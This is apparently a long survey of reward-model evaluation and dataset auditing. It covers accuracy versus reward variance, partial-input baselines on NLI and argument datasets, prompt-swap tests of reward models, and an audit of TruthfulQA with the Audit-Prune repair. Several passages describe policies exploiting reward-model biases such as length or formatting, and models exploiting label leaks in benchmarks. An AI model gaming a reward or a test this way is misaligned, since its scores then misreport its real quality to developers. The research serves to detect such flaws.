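A policy can earn a length bonus on every prompt by writing more, so the bonus is not independent noise. The formula also did not always hold in the experiments. With one true judge, the true score hardly fell as optimisation against the substitutes became stronger. With another, it fell for nearly all the substitutes, although the substitutes' accuracies were similar.

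Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, go further and report that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. This evidence is weaker because they used small T5 models and one question-answering dataset, and they judged the final policies with other reward models that were 70 to 78% accurate, barely higher than the best reward model they tested.

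### The size of the gaps between scores

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap. Suppose a policy almost always answers a prompt with one of three responses, A, B or C, listed from best to worst. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and gives low scores only to terrible responses that the policy almost never writes. Both models rank every pair correctly, but the second gives the policy almost no incentive to write A rather than B or C.

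*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. The paper proves a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. This bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound becomes ten times as long. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow to improve a policy if its reward variance is low enough.

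They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with another reward model serving as the true judge. They put all reward scores on a common scale first, because multiplying every score by ten would otherwise raise the variance a hundredfold. One reward model was a version of the judge with its scores compressed, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. It improved the policy much more slowly than a reward model with 63% accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs and a variance of 0.630. Across the reward models, the true gain after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs.

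The negative figure arises partly because Razin and colleagues included a model designed to be accurate but slow, and they don't conclude that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy and variance together predicted the true gain better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94. In longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and the true reward sometimes began to fall. High variance doesn't protect against bias either. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and the policies did not improve correspondingly.

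The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so the best reward model depends on the policy. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score can't reflect this.

### Which errors do harm

Accuracy also counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the harm depends on what the policy is likely to write. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, the push that a response y receives is

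π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the policy's current probability of writing y, r(y) is its score, and V is the policy's average score. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect, because π(y) is close to zero. So does an error that leaves a poor response below the average, because the push is still downwards.

The formula also shows how a reward model's error can help. Suppose the policy writes a mediocre answer (true reward 0.8) 10% of the time, an excellent one (reward 1) 0.1% of the time, and bad ones (reward −1) otherwise. The average reward is then about −0.82. The mediocre answer gets a push of 0.10 × 1.62 = 0.162, and the excellent one gets 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer about 90 times as strongly and can get stuck there. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer as bad would prevent this.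 The damaging errors are high scores for bad responses and middling scores for bad responses that the policy already writes often. A bias towards length or formatting can easily produce both, since a policy can make a bad response long and well formatted.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model scored all the rejected responses below the policy's average. They tried it on four language models, each trained with 13 different reward models. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but it was still unreliable, because its rank correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

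### Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

For most of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% on those prompts. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. The average quality of each model's choices correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score.

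The result for reinforcement learning was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained one policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Policies were significantly worse when the reward model started from a different language model family than the policy or was trained on different prompts, and some of the top-scoring reward models often brought no improvement. Other benchmarks showed the same contrast between best-of-N and PPO.

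The difference makes sense because best-of-N only chooses among responses that the original policy already writes, and with 16 candidates it can't search very far for a reward model's mistakes. PPO, by contrast, changes the policy step by step, so its responses drift away from those in the test set.

### Evidence in favour of accuracy

The strongest evidence that accuracy does predict policy quality comes from human votes on the trained policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine well-known reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The response that the reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and one at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected response. They trained on these pairs with DPO, a method that adjusts a policy directly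 on such pairs. They then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

Of all the measures tested, the reward model's accuracy on an earlier set of 16,038 human preference pairs best predicted how the policies would do in the votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Those pairs and a set of questions with checkable answers together make up Preference Proxy Evaluations. Measures that first combined the verdicts into a ranking of whole language models had almost no predictive value, which is another case of aggregation discarding useful information. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

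This shows that accuracy on the right pairs can be informative, but the result has limits. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. DPO used a fixed set of responses, so the policy could not find new ways to get a high score, and Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may behave differently. The preference pairs and the final votes also came from the same website. If its users like a certain style, a reward model that favours that style will score well on the pairs and train a policy that wins votes. When the team adjusted the votes for style, the correlation fell slightly.

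Accuracy on the questions with checkable answers predicted the votes less well. The 20-billion-parameter version of the reward model InternLM2 averaged 63% on these questions and the 7-billion version averaged 60%, but the policy trained with the 20-billion version was rated 1173, while the one trained with the 7-billion version was rated 1204. The untrained Llama model was rated 1178.

In simulated robot tasks, *RoboReward* (2026) also found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of training with it. However, it measured accuracy by the average size of the errors in the reward, which, unlike a ranking score, takes the gaps between rewards into account. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks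 achieve, so the choice of test pairs seems to matter a great deal.

### Uses of held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy is useful for catching failures, since a reward model that scores near 50% on pairs has learned almost nothing that predicts the labels. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, so accuracy is a reasonable basis for choosing one for that purpose.

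For reinforcement learning, accuracy is more informative when developers measure it on responses from the policy that the reward model will train. One of the reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiment scored 76% on UltraFeedback pairs but only 59% on the policy's own responses, and reward models with this profile trained policies poorly. Collecting more than two responses per prompt helps a little. With five, Wen and colleagues found that the correlation between accuracy and policy quality rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Developers can also check the weakest category of prompts. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's low category scores predicted the human votes better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area during training.

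Someone auditing the dataset can conclude from a held-out accuracy of 75% that something in the text predicts the label three times out of four. That something could be the quality of the answers, their length, or a mixture of the two.

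## Predicting the label with part of the input hidden

A partial-input test is one way to narrow down what predicts the label. The auditor removes a part of every example that should be necessary for the task, trains a classifier on the rest, and measures how often it still gets the label right. For instance, nobody should be able to tell whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both. If a classifier can tell from one sentence alone, the wording of that sentence predicts the label.

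### Running the test

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, divide the test into four steps. The auditor chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model on the cut training examples, and measures its accuracy on the cut test examples. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that deleting text from an existing model's input, instead of training a new one, would give an ambiguous result, because the model might be behaving as usual or reacting to an unfamiliar kind of input.

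Two classifiers are worth training. One that uses only word counts trains in minutes, and its weights show which words predict the label. A fine-tuned language model takes longer to train and is harder to interpret, but it can find leaks that depend on word order or meaning.

Related examples should all go in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise a classifier can memorise that a particular response usually wins and score well on other pairs that contain it, even if the data has no general pattern. Separating related examples can also make the score too low. If every text appears twice with opposite labels and the split puts one copy in each set, a classifier that has memorised the training copy will get the test copy wrong and may score below chance.

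The baseline accuracy is the share of the most common label, because a classifier can reach it by always predicting that label. In shuffled preference pairs, this share is about 50%. If 85% of a dataset's labels are the same, 85% accuracy doesn't show that the visible part of the input predicts the label.

### Sentences written to fit a label

The test became well known in 2018 through MultiNLI and SNLI, a similar collection of sentence pairs. Paid writers read a sentence (the premise) and wrote three more (the hypotheses): one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one definitely false. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and two-word phrases, on the hypotheses alone. It predicted 67.0% of the SNLI labels correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9%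 and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same guessing strategy.

The writing task explains much of this. The writers seem to have adopted shortcuts for each label. To write a true sentence, they made the premise more general, so that a dog became an "animal" and a beach became "outdoors", or they deleted words from it. For a sentence that might be true, they added an adjective or a purpose. For a false one, they used "nobody" or "no", or had people "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many premises described photos of dogs. Sentence length also helped predict the label, since true sentences tended to be short and possibly true ones long.

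The SNLI guidelines may have primed the writers. Their example premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers mentioned "animals outdoors", puppies running "to catch a stick" and pets "sitting on a couch". In the dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" both became signs of a true sentence, and purpose clauses became a sign of a possibly true one.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which fastText had classified correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Keeping only the hard examples would not clean the dataset. If an auditor removes every false sentence that contains "no", the word will appear only in the other two classes and will predict those classes instead.

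In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural version of the test on ten datasets. On six, the model did better than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, but the hypothesis alone also helped predict the label in datasets where nobody had been asked to write hypotheses. One of these, SPR, was generated with templates from older linguistic annotations. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on it, higher than the best published result for a model that used both sentences (80.6%).

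On the other four datasets, the model scored the same as always guessing the most common label, but for at least one of them this is weak evidence that the hypotheses don't give away the label. DPR tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and its hypotheses spell out one reading, such as "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". A person can guess that this reading is wrong without seeing the premise. The 2018 model scored 50%, probably because it lacked the common-sense knowledge to do the same, and a stronger classifier might well have succeeded.

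### Near-human scores on an argument test

Niven and Kao (2019) used the test in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* to explain a suspiciously good result. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. In its best run, BERT scored 77%, close to the 79.8% average of people without training in the task.

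With both the claim and the reason hidden, no argument remained, but BERT still reached 71% accuracy in its best run. One of the cues was the word "not". Across the whole dataset, exactly one of the two warrants contained "not" in 64% of the examples, and that warrant was correct in 61% of those cases. On the test set, it was correct only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other cues too.

Niven and Kao account for the remaining six points by adding the four points gained from restoring the reason to the two gained from restoring the claim. This is weak evidence, because each figure is the best of a set of runs, and the gain from restoring both parts need not equal the sum of the separate gains.

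Their second experiment is much more convincing. They added a copy of each example with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. A rule that uses only the warrants picks the same one in both copies, so it is right exactly half the time. BERT, trained on the original data, scored at most 53% on the balanced test set, with a median of about 50%.

### Data written by language models

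Replacing human writers with language models can make labels easier to predict from the hypotheses alone. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the same instructions as the SNLI writers and had them write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. They trained a word-counting classifier and BERT on only the hypotheses, and checked 300 labels from each dataset by hand.

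| Author of the hypotheses | Labels that the checkers agreed with | Accuracy of word counts | Accuracy of BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 92.7% | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 92% | 96% |

GPT-4's data had the most accurate labels and the largest leak, so checking labels one by one would have made it look like the best of the four. The leak came from repeated phrases such as "swimming in a pool", which appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 false sentences. Some giveaway words, such as Mistral's "couch", came from the sample answers in the instructions.

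BERT trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, higher than it scored on other human-written ones. GPT-4 seems to have used some of the same patterns as people, but more consistently. These models are now old, and newer ones may write with more variety, but the test takes little compute and can be run on any generated dataset.

New datasets still leak labels through features other than wording. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined five benchmarks for identifying which step caused an AI agent to fail at a task. It hid the content of the steps and kept only their positions. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. In the rest, the step is labelled by convention. Where such cases dominate, the labelled step is almost always the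 point at which the agent gave up, so always choosing the last step is almost always right. On the confirmed cases alone, rules based on position had nearly random accuracy.

### Preference pairs without the prompt

In preference data, the natural part to hide is the prompt. The auditor trains a classifier to pick the chosen response from the two responses alone. Success is a weaker sign of trouble here than in the sentence-pair datasets, where the label is supposed to describe a relation between two texts, because a preference label partly describes the response itself. Annotators are right to mark down broken grammar, a sum that doesn't add up or an answer that stops mid-sentence, and these faults are visible without the prompt. The classifier can often infer the question from the response as well. Success is also a weaker sign of trouble on benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and HaluEval (which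 tests whether models can recognise made-up answers), because a classifier with enough factual knowledge can spot many false answers without seeing the question.

A classifier that sees only the responses can score above 50% on a sound dataset. Suppose that in 30% of pairs, the rejected response contains an error that anyone could see without the prompt. If the classifier catches all of these errors and guesses on the other pairs, its accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%, and its gain over chance comes entirely from real errors. A classifier could also reach 65% on another dataset just because the chosen responses tend to be longer.

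The auditor can hide more of the input to tell these cases apart. *Style over Substance* (2026) did this with preferences between descriptions of emotions written by seven systems. A classifier given only the lengths of the two descriptions scored 56.1 out of 100. One given only the identities of the systems that wrote them scored 65.5, and one given both scored 65.8. A language model fine-tuned to judge the text itself scored 66.5, and a judge with access to audio and video scored 66.8.

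Some systems may write better descriptions, in which case the name of the system is a legitimate predictor of the preference. But the judges barely beat a classifier given none of the text, so their scores are no evidence that they understood the descriptions. Style also reveals which system wrote a description, since a simple text classifier identified the system 99.5% of the time. Matching the descriptions on length hardly changed the results.

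*RRM* (2024), from Google DeepMind and two universities, argues that the usual format of preference data makes it hard for a reward model to distinguish a preference that depends on the prompt from a general preference for length or a certain format. Each pair of responses normally comes with one prompt, so nothing in the data separates the two. Adding training examples designed to remove such artifacts raised the paper's reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%.

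### What reward models take from the prompt

Training a classifier without the prompt tests the data. An auditor can also test whether an existing reward model uses the prompt, by keeping the responses and swapping the prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tried this with six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four others drawn at random. Depending on the model, 88 to 99% of responses scored highest under their own prompt, compared with 20% expected by chance. A wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. When they replaced the response with a stock reply, the original prompt gave the highest score only about 20% of the time, so the result doesn't come from some prompts getting high scores whatever the response.

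These reward models use the prompt to judge whether a response is on topic. But the two responses in a preference pair are usually both on topic, so both get the bonus for relevance and it cancels out. For example, a reward model that gave 3 points for being on topic and 1 point for being the longer response would pass the swap test perfectly and still choose the longer response in every such pair. Elazar and colleagues, who swapped premises between sentence pairs, similarly warn that a model that relies on word overlap will do well on this kind of test, because randomly matched texts share few words.

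A better test adds a second prompt that reverses which response is better. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) generates such prompts for existing pairs. In a blind check of 200 cases, annotators preferred the originally worse response under the new prompt 99% of the time, and they judged 91% of the new prompts to be natural requests. If each pair appears once under each prompt, a rule that ignores the prompt scores exactly 50%, as in Niven and Kao's balanced test. *RMGAP* (2026) extends the idea to four responses, with a prompt written to favour each one.

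Reward models with similar held-out accuracy can differ in how much they use the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with three objectives, and the accuracies were almost equal, from 74.5% to 75.3%. But the average drop in score when the prompt was wrong ranged from 1.95 to 2.76 standard deviations.

Pairwise training uses only the difference between two scores, so a reward model can add any fixed amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt without changing its training loss or accuracy. This is harmless when a developer picks the best response to one prompt, but not when they pool responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared models that had learned each prompt's average rating with models that had learned only the differences within a prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models that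 had learned only differences were slightly more accurate on pairs (76.1% against 75.3%). But the 30% of responses they scored highest had a lower mean helpfulness rating (3.23 out of 4, against 3.35 for the other models).

They also replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." With the real prompts, the six reward models' average score for each prompt correlated at 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human rating on the original HelpSteer dataset. With the fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Scores based on the responses alone barely predicted which prompts had received good answers, although the unusual input may account for some of the drop.

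The input in these tests should be formatted exactly as in training. Omitting the end marker reduced the wrong-prompt penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models whose input normally ends with one, enough to make a model look far less sensitive to the prompt than it is.

### Leaks that the test misses

If a partial-input test finds nothing, the dataset may still have a leak in the combination of its parts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI, one to the premise and one to the hypothesis:

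| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | possibly true | false |
| C | false | true | possibly true |
| E | possibly true | false | true |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so neither sentence's code word helps predict the label by itself, but the two together always identify it. A model trained on both sentences could score 100% without understanding either.

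The opposite length biases on factual and advice prompts, which cancelled out in the pooled figures, are a leak of this kind. If the answers didn't reveal which kind of prompt they came from, a response-only classifier would score 50%, while a reward model with access to the prompt could reach 70% on length alone.

Real datasets have such leaks too. On SNLI, Feng and colleagues trained BERT on the hypothesis alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples that the hypothesis alone could not. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The correct label was "false", and similar training examples described children smiling at a camera. SNLI is not supposed to test this kind of reasoning, though it could be called common sense about photographs. Niven and Kao also found that BERT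 rose above chance on their balanced test when they included the negated claims in the training data, which they attributed to patterns in the combination of claims and warrants.

Passing the test is less informative if the dataset was filtered using it. SWAG, a multiple-choice test, uses wrong answers selected to fool a group of simple classifiers, including some that saw only part of the input. BERT, given the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues suggest that such filtering may produce data just hard enough to fool the classifiers that did the filtering.

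### Leaks that models do not rely on

A leak in the data doesn't prove that a model with the full input depends on it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis said that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she was walking the ox in a green field, and in the new one, she was on its back in the middle of the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would give the same answer for both premises and get the new one wrong.

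They made 600 such edits, half in SNLI and half in a related dataset, and tested versions of the language model RoBERTa trained on the unedited data. Accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of label change and 42% for the eighth, from possibly true to true. They conclude that partial-input results are "agnostic warning signs". The models could be ignoring the context, but only testing the models themselves can show whether they are. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) draws the same distinction for data on agent failures.

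The title of Srikanth and Rudinger's paper is too strong, though, because a model can use the context and still rely on the leak. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) collected phrases that strongly predict a label in SNLI, then compared test examples where the phrases point to the right label with examples where they point to the wrong one. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet all used both sentences. They scored 98 to 99% when the phrases pointed to the right label, but only 71 to 76% when they pointed to the wrong one. Some of the conflicting examples may be harder for other reasons, but a gap of more than 20 points suggests that the phrases influenced the models' predictions.

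Models rely on leaks more in some datasets than in others. Elazar and colleagues took cases where a model had answered "true" or "false" and replaced the premise with a random one. The answer should then change, because the two sentences are no longer related. For models trained on MultiNLI, it changed only 47 to 82% of the time. For models trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, it changed at least 97% of the time after a similar swap, even though that dataset has a larger leak.

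The swap must change the correct answer. Elazar and colleagues dropped SNLI from their study because only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked were unrelated. SNLI's captions describe so many similar people that a random premise often contradicted the hypothesis.

They also added randomly matched pairs to the MultiNLI training data, labelled as unrelated. One model, T5-large, then changed 99.7% of its answers after a swap, up from 71.5%. Its accuracy on the ordinary test examples stayed at 89.3%.

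## A worked audit of the TruthfulQA benchmark

In January 2025, two researchers showed that the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, gave away many of its answers. Its makers repaired it, but two other groups found that the repaired version also gave away answers. One of those groups released a second repair in September 2026.

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. Its premise is that a model trained to imitate text from the web will also learn the web's common errors. For example, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck when asked what happens if you smash a mirror. The best model tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person.

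Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 questions themselves. They tested the first batch on GPT-3 and kept the 437 questions that it didn't consistently get right, then wrote another 380 without testing them. They also collected true and false reference answers to every question, mainly to help a person judge the answers that models wrote. To cover different phrasings, they included variations on the same answer and searched the web for more versions of each misconception.

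An outside checker reviewed one true and one false reference answer for each of 100 questions and disagreed with the labels on 7% of the questions. This is good evidence that most labels are right, but it isn't evidence that the true and false answers are written in similar ways.

### The odd one out

The reference answers also became the options in a multiple-choice test. In the version called MC1, each question has one true answer and several false ones. The original scoring method measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the other options, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. Later users put all the options into one prompt, which let the model compare them.

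Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed how much this comparison reveals about the correct answer. One question asks what happens if you stare at your reflection in a lake. Five of the six options are events such as drowning, falling in, or falling in love with yourself, and the sixth is that nothing happens. The five false options are versions of the same misconception, so the true answer is the one that doesn't resemble the others.

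A second rule eliminates any option that implies another. If Jesus turned water into wine, then water can be turned into wine, so the first statement can't be the only correct answer in a list that contains both.

Turner applied the rules by hand to 256 questions. Always picking the odd one out was right 73% of the time, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. A simple decision tree, which applied whichever rule left fewer options and then guessed among them, reached 79.6% without using the question. The reported state of the art in November 2024 was 80.8%. The 79.6% figure is theoretical, and a flaw in the hand labelling may have made it slightly too high. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules instead, the tree scored 66.6%.

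### The binary-choice version

In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a version of their benchmark that has only two options per question, so there is no odd one out. They chose each false answer by hand to express the misconception, and matched it to the true answer in format and length where possible.

They also ran the same models on both versions to check whether the flaw had inflated earlier results. The scores were very highly correlated, most models did better on the new version, and none did much worse. They argue that capable models should have done better on the old version if its longer lists had given them useful hints. They conclude that past results are probably valid, but recommend the new version because future models might exploit the hints.

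This comparison could easily miss a moderate effect, because random guessing is right half the time with two options but only about 22% of the time with the longer lists. A model that always answers half the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest would score 75% on the binary version and 61% on MC1. If hints doubled its MC1 accuracy on the questions it would otherwise guess, from 22% to 44%, its MC1 score would rise 11 points to 72%, still below its binary score.

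### Finding the true answer without the question

Many answers in the binary version can also be identified without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small language model Qwen3-4B on half of the benchmark to pick the true answer from the two options alone. It was right 83% of the time on the other half. A much smaller model, DeBERTa, did about as well.

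Some of that 83% may come from factual knowledge instead of style, since a model that has learned that swallowed watermelon seeds don't sprout can reject the claim that they grow in your stomach.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, removed this ambiguity by using a classifier that has no access to facts. It sees only six numbers for each answer:

- whether the answer opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
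- how many negation words it contains
- what share of its words are hedges, such as "may" or "usually"
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- the number of different words divided by the total number of words

They trained a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the six features, and kept both answers to a question on the same side of every train-test split. The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. When they randomly swapped the labels within pairs, the average AUC was 0.497, so chance doesn't explain the result. The 68.9% isn't directly comparable with the 83%, because this classifier labels each answer separately instead of choosing between two.

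The usual aggregate checks would not have revealed this leak. The file has 790 true and 790 false answers. (It leaves out 27 of the original questions, which had no suitable false answer.) True answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6. But 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

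To find out which features mattered, Namjoo and colleagues removed them one at a time or in groups and trained the classifier again:

| Features removed | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| Opening negation | 68.9% | 0.714 |
| Number of negation words | 62.5% | 0.641 |
| Both negation features | 58.2% | 0.592 |
| Hedging | 68.0% | 0.707 |
| Word count, word length and word variety | 68.5% | 0.674 |

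Most of the classifier's signal comes from negation. Removing the opening negation feature alone barely affects performance, because the count of negation words includes the opening one and so retains most of the same information. Removing the count lowers performance much more, and removing both features lowers it the most.

### When "no" is the right answer

Namjoo and colleagues caution that a negative answer is often appropriate because the questions are about misconceptions. For example, the truthful answer to "Can coughing stop a heart attack?" is no, and an answer without negation would sound contrived. The pattern therefore comes at least partly from the subject matter rather than from careless writing.

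It still affects what a score means. A model that tended to deny whatever a question suggested would score above chance without knowing anything about hearts or mirrors. It would lose points only on questions with a surprising "yes." Namjoo and colleagues argue that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't have answers this easy to guess, and that seems right even though every individual "no" may be correct.

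The leak doesn't prove that models use it when they can see the question, as Chandak and colleagues also point out. The danger is greater when a model has seen examples from the benchmark, because it can then learn how the true answers tend to look. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that have seen no examples from it, and suspected that examples would make a model look more truthful than it is. It is easy to expose a model to the benchmark by accident, as happened when TruthfulQA prompts ended up in UltraFeedback.

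### Audit-Prune

Namjoo and colleagues repaired the benchmark by removing pairs, using a procedure they call Audit-Prune. It gives each pair i a score for how strongly it reinforces the differences that the classifier relies on:

b_i = Σ_f |β_f| × |Δz_i,f| × s_i,f

The sum runs over the six features. For each feature f, Δz_i,f is the true answer's value minus the false answer's, divided by the feature's standard deviation, and β_f is the feature's weight in the classifier. s_i,f is 1 if Δz_i,f has the same sign as its average across the dataset, and 0 otherwise.

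Suppose negation count has a weight of 0.8 and word count has a weight of 0.2, and that true answers average higher on both. In one pair, the true answer is two standard deviations higher than the false answer on negation count and one standard deviation lower on word count. Negation count adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the pair's score, b. Word count adds nothing, because the true answer is shorter in this pair and true answers are usually longer. If the other features are equal, b is 1.6.

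The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the classifier on the current pairs and measure its AUC on held-out answers.
2. If the AUC is above a chosen threshold θ, remove the pair with the highest score, recalculate everything and repeat.
3. Once the AUC is at or below θ, go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC above θ. Repeat until no more can return.

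The recalculation in step 2 is essential. When Namjoo and colleagues scored all the pairs once and removed them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583, probably because each removal changes which features best separate the remaining answers.

They recommend a θ of 0.53. At that threshold, step 3 restored 89 pairs, and the final set, TruthfulQA-476, keeps 476 of the original 790. The six-feature classifier's accuracy on it is 52.2% and its AUC is 0.528, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.503 to 0.557. The interval lies just above the chance level of 0.5, so a faint signal is still detectable.

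The losses were uneven across topics. All 37 categories kept at least one pair, but politics fell from 10 pairs to 1, nutrition from 16 to 3 and superstitions from 22 to 6, while the general misconceptions category kept 78 of its 100. The cleaned set is therefore a poor test of whether a model repeats superstitions, one of the original benchmark's more distinctive subjects.

Cleaning the benchmark left model rankings mostly unchanged. Across 14 openly available models, the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between scores on the cleaned set and on the full benchmark was 0.915. Random sets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so the cleaning changed the rankings slightly more than a typical random cut would. Whether this is good or bad is hard to say, since a successful repair should lower the rank of any model that had benefited from the leak. The models also range from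 the tiny distilgpt2 to a 14-billion-parameter model, and such large differences in ability tend to keep rankings stable even when the questions change.

A more direct test used 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answers opened with a negation, contained a hedge and were longer, while the true ones were short, plain assertions. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on text representations from nine language models, using either the full benchmark or the cleaned set. When trained on the full benchmark, the classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer only 26.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had evidently learned to rely on the cues. Training on the cleaned set raised its accuracy to 45.0%, which is still below chance and suggests that the cleaning weakened the shortcut without eliminating it. The awkward wording of the reversed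 answers may also have lowered the classifiers' accuracy. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on the reversed pairs, and none changed significantly on a second set of naturally written answers.

### The same audit on other benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues ran the six-feature audit on 13 other benchmarks. The worst result was an AUC of 0.973 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, where nearly all of the signal came from length. The made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

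The construction of HaluEval explains the gap. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took short correct answers from an existing dataset and had ChatGPT write a false alternative to each. Their instructions limited the false answer to about five words more than the correct one. Five extra words is a lot when the correct answer is a single word such as "Conservative", and ChatGPT exceeded even this limit on average. ChatGPT then chose the more plausible of two false candidates, which did not necessarily remove answers that were too long.

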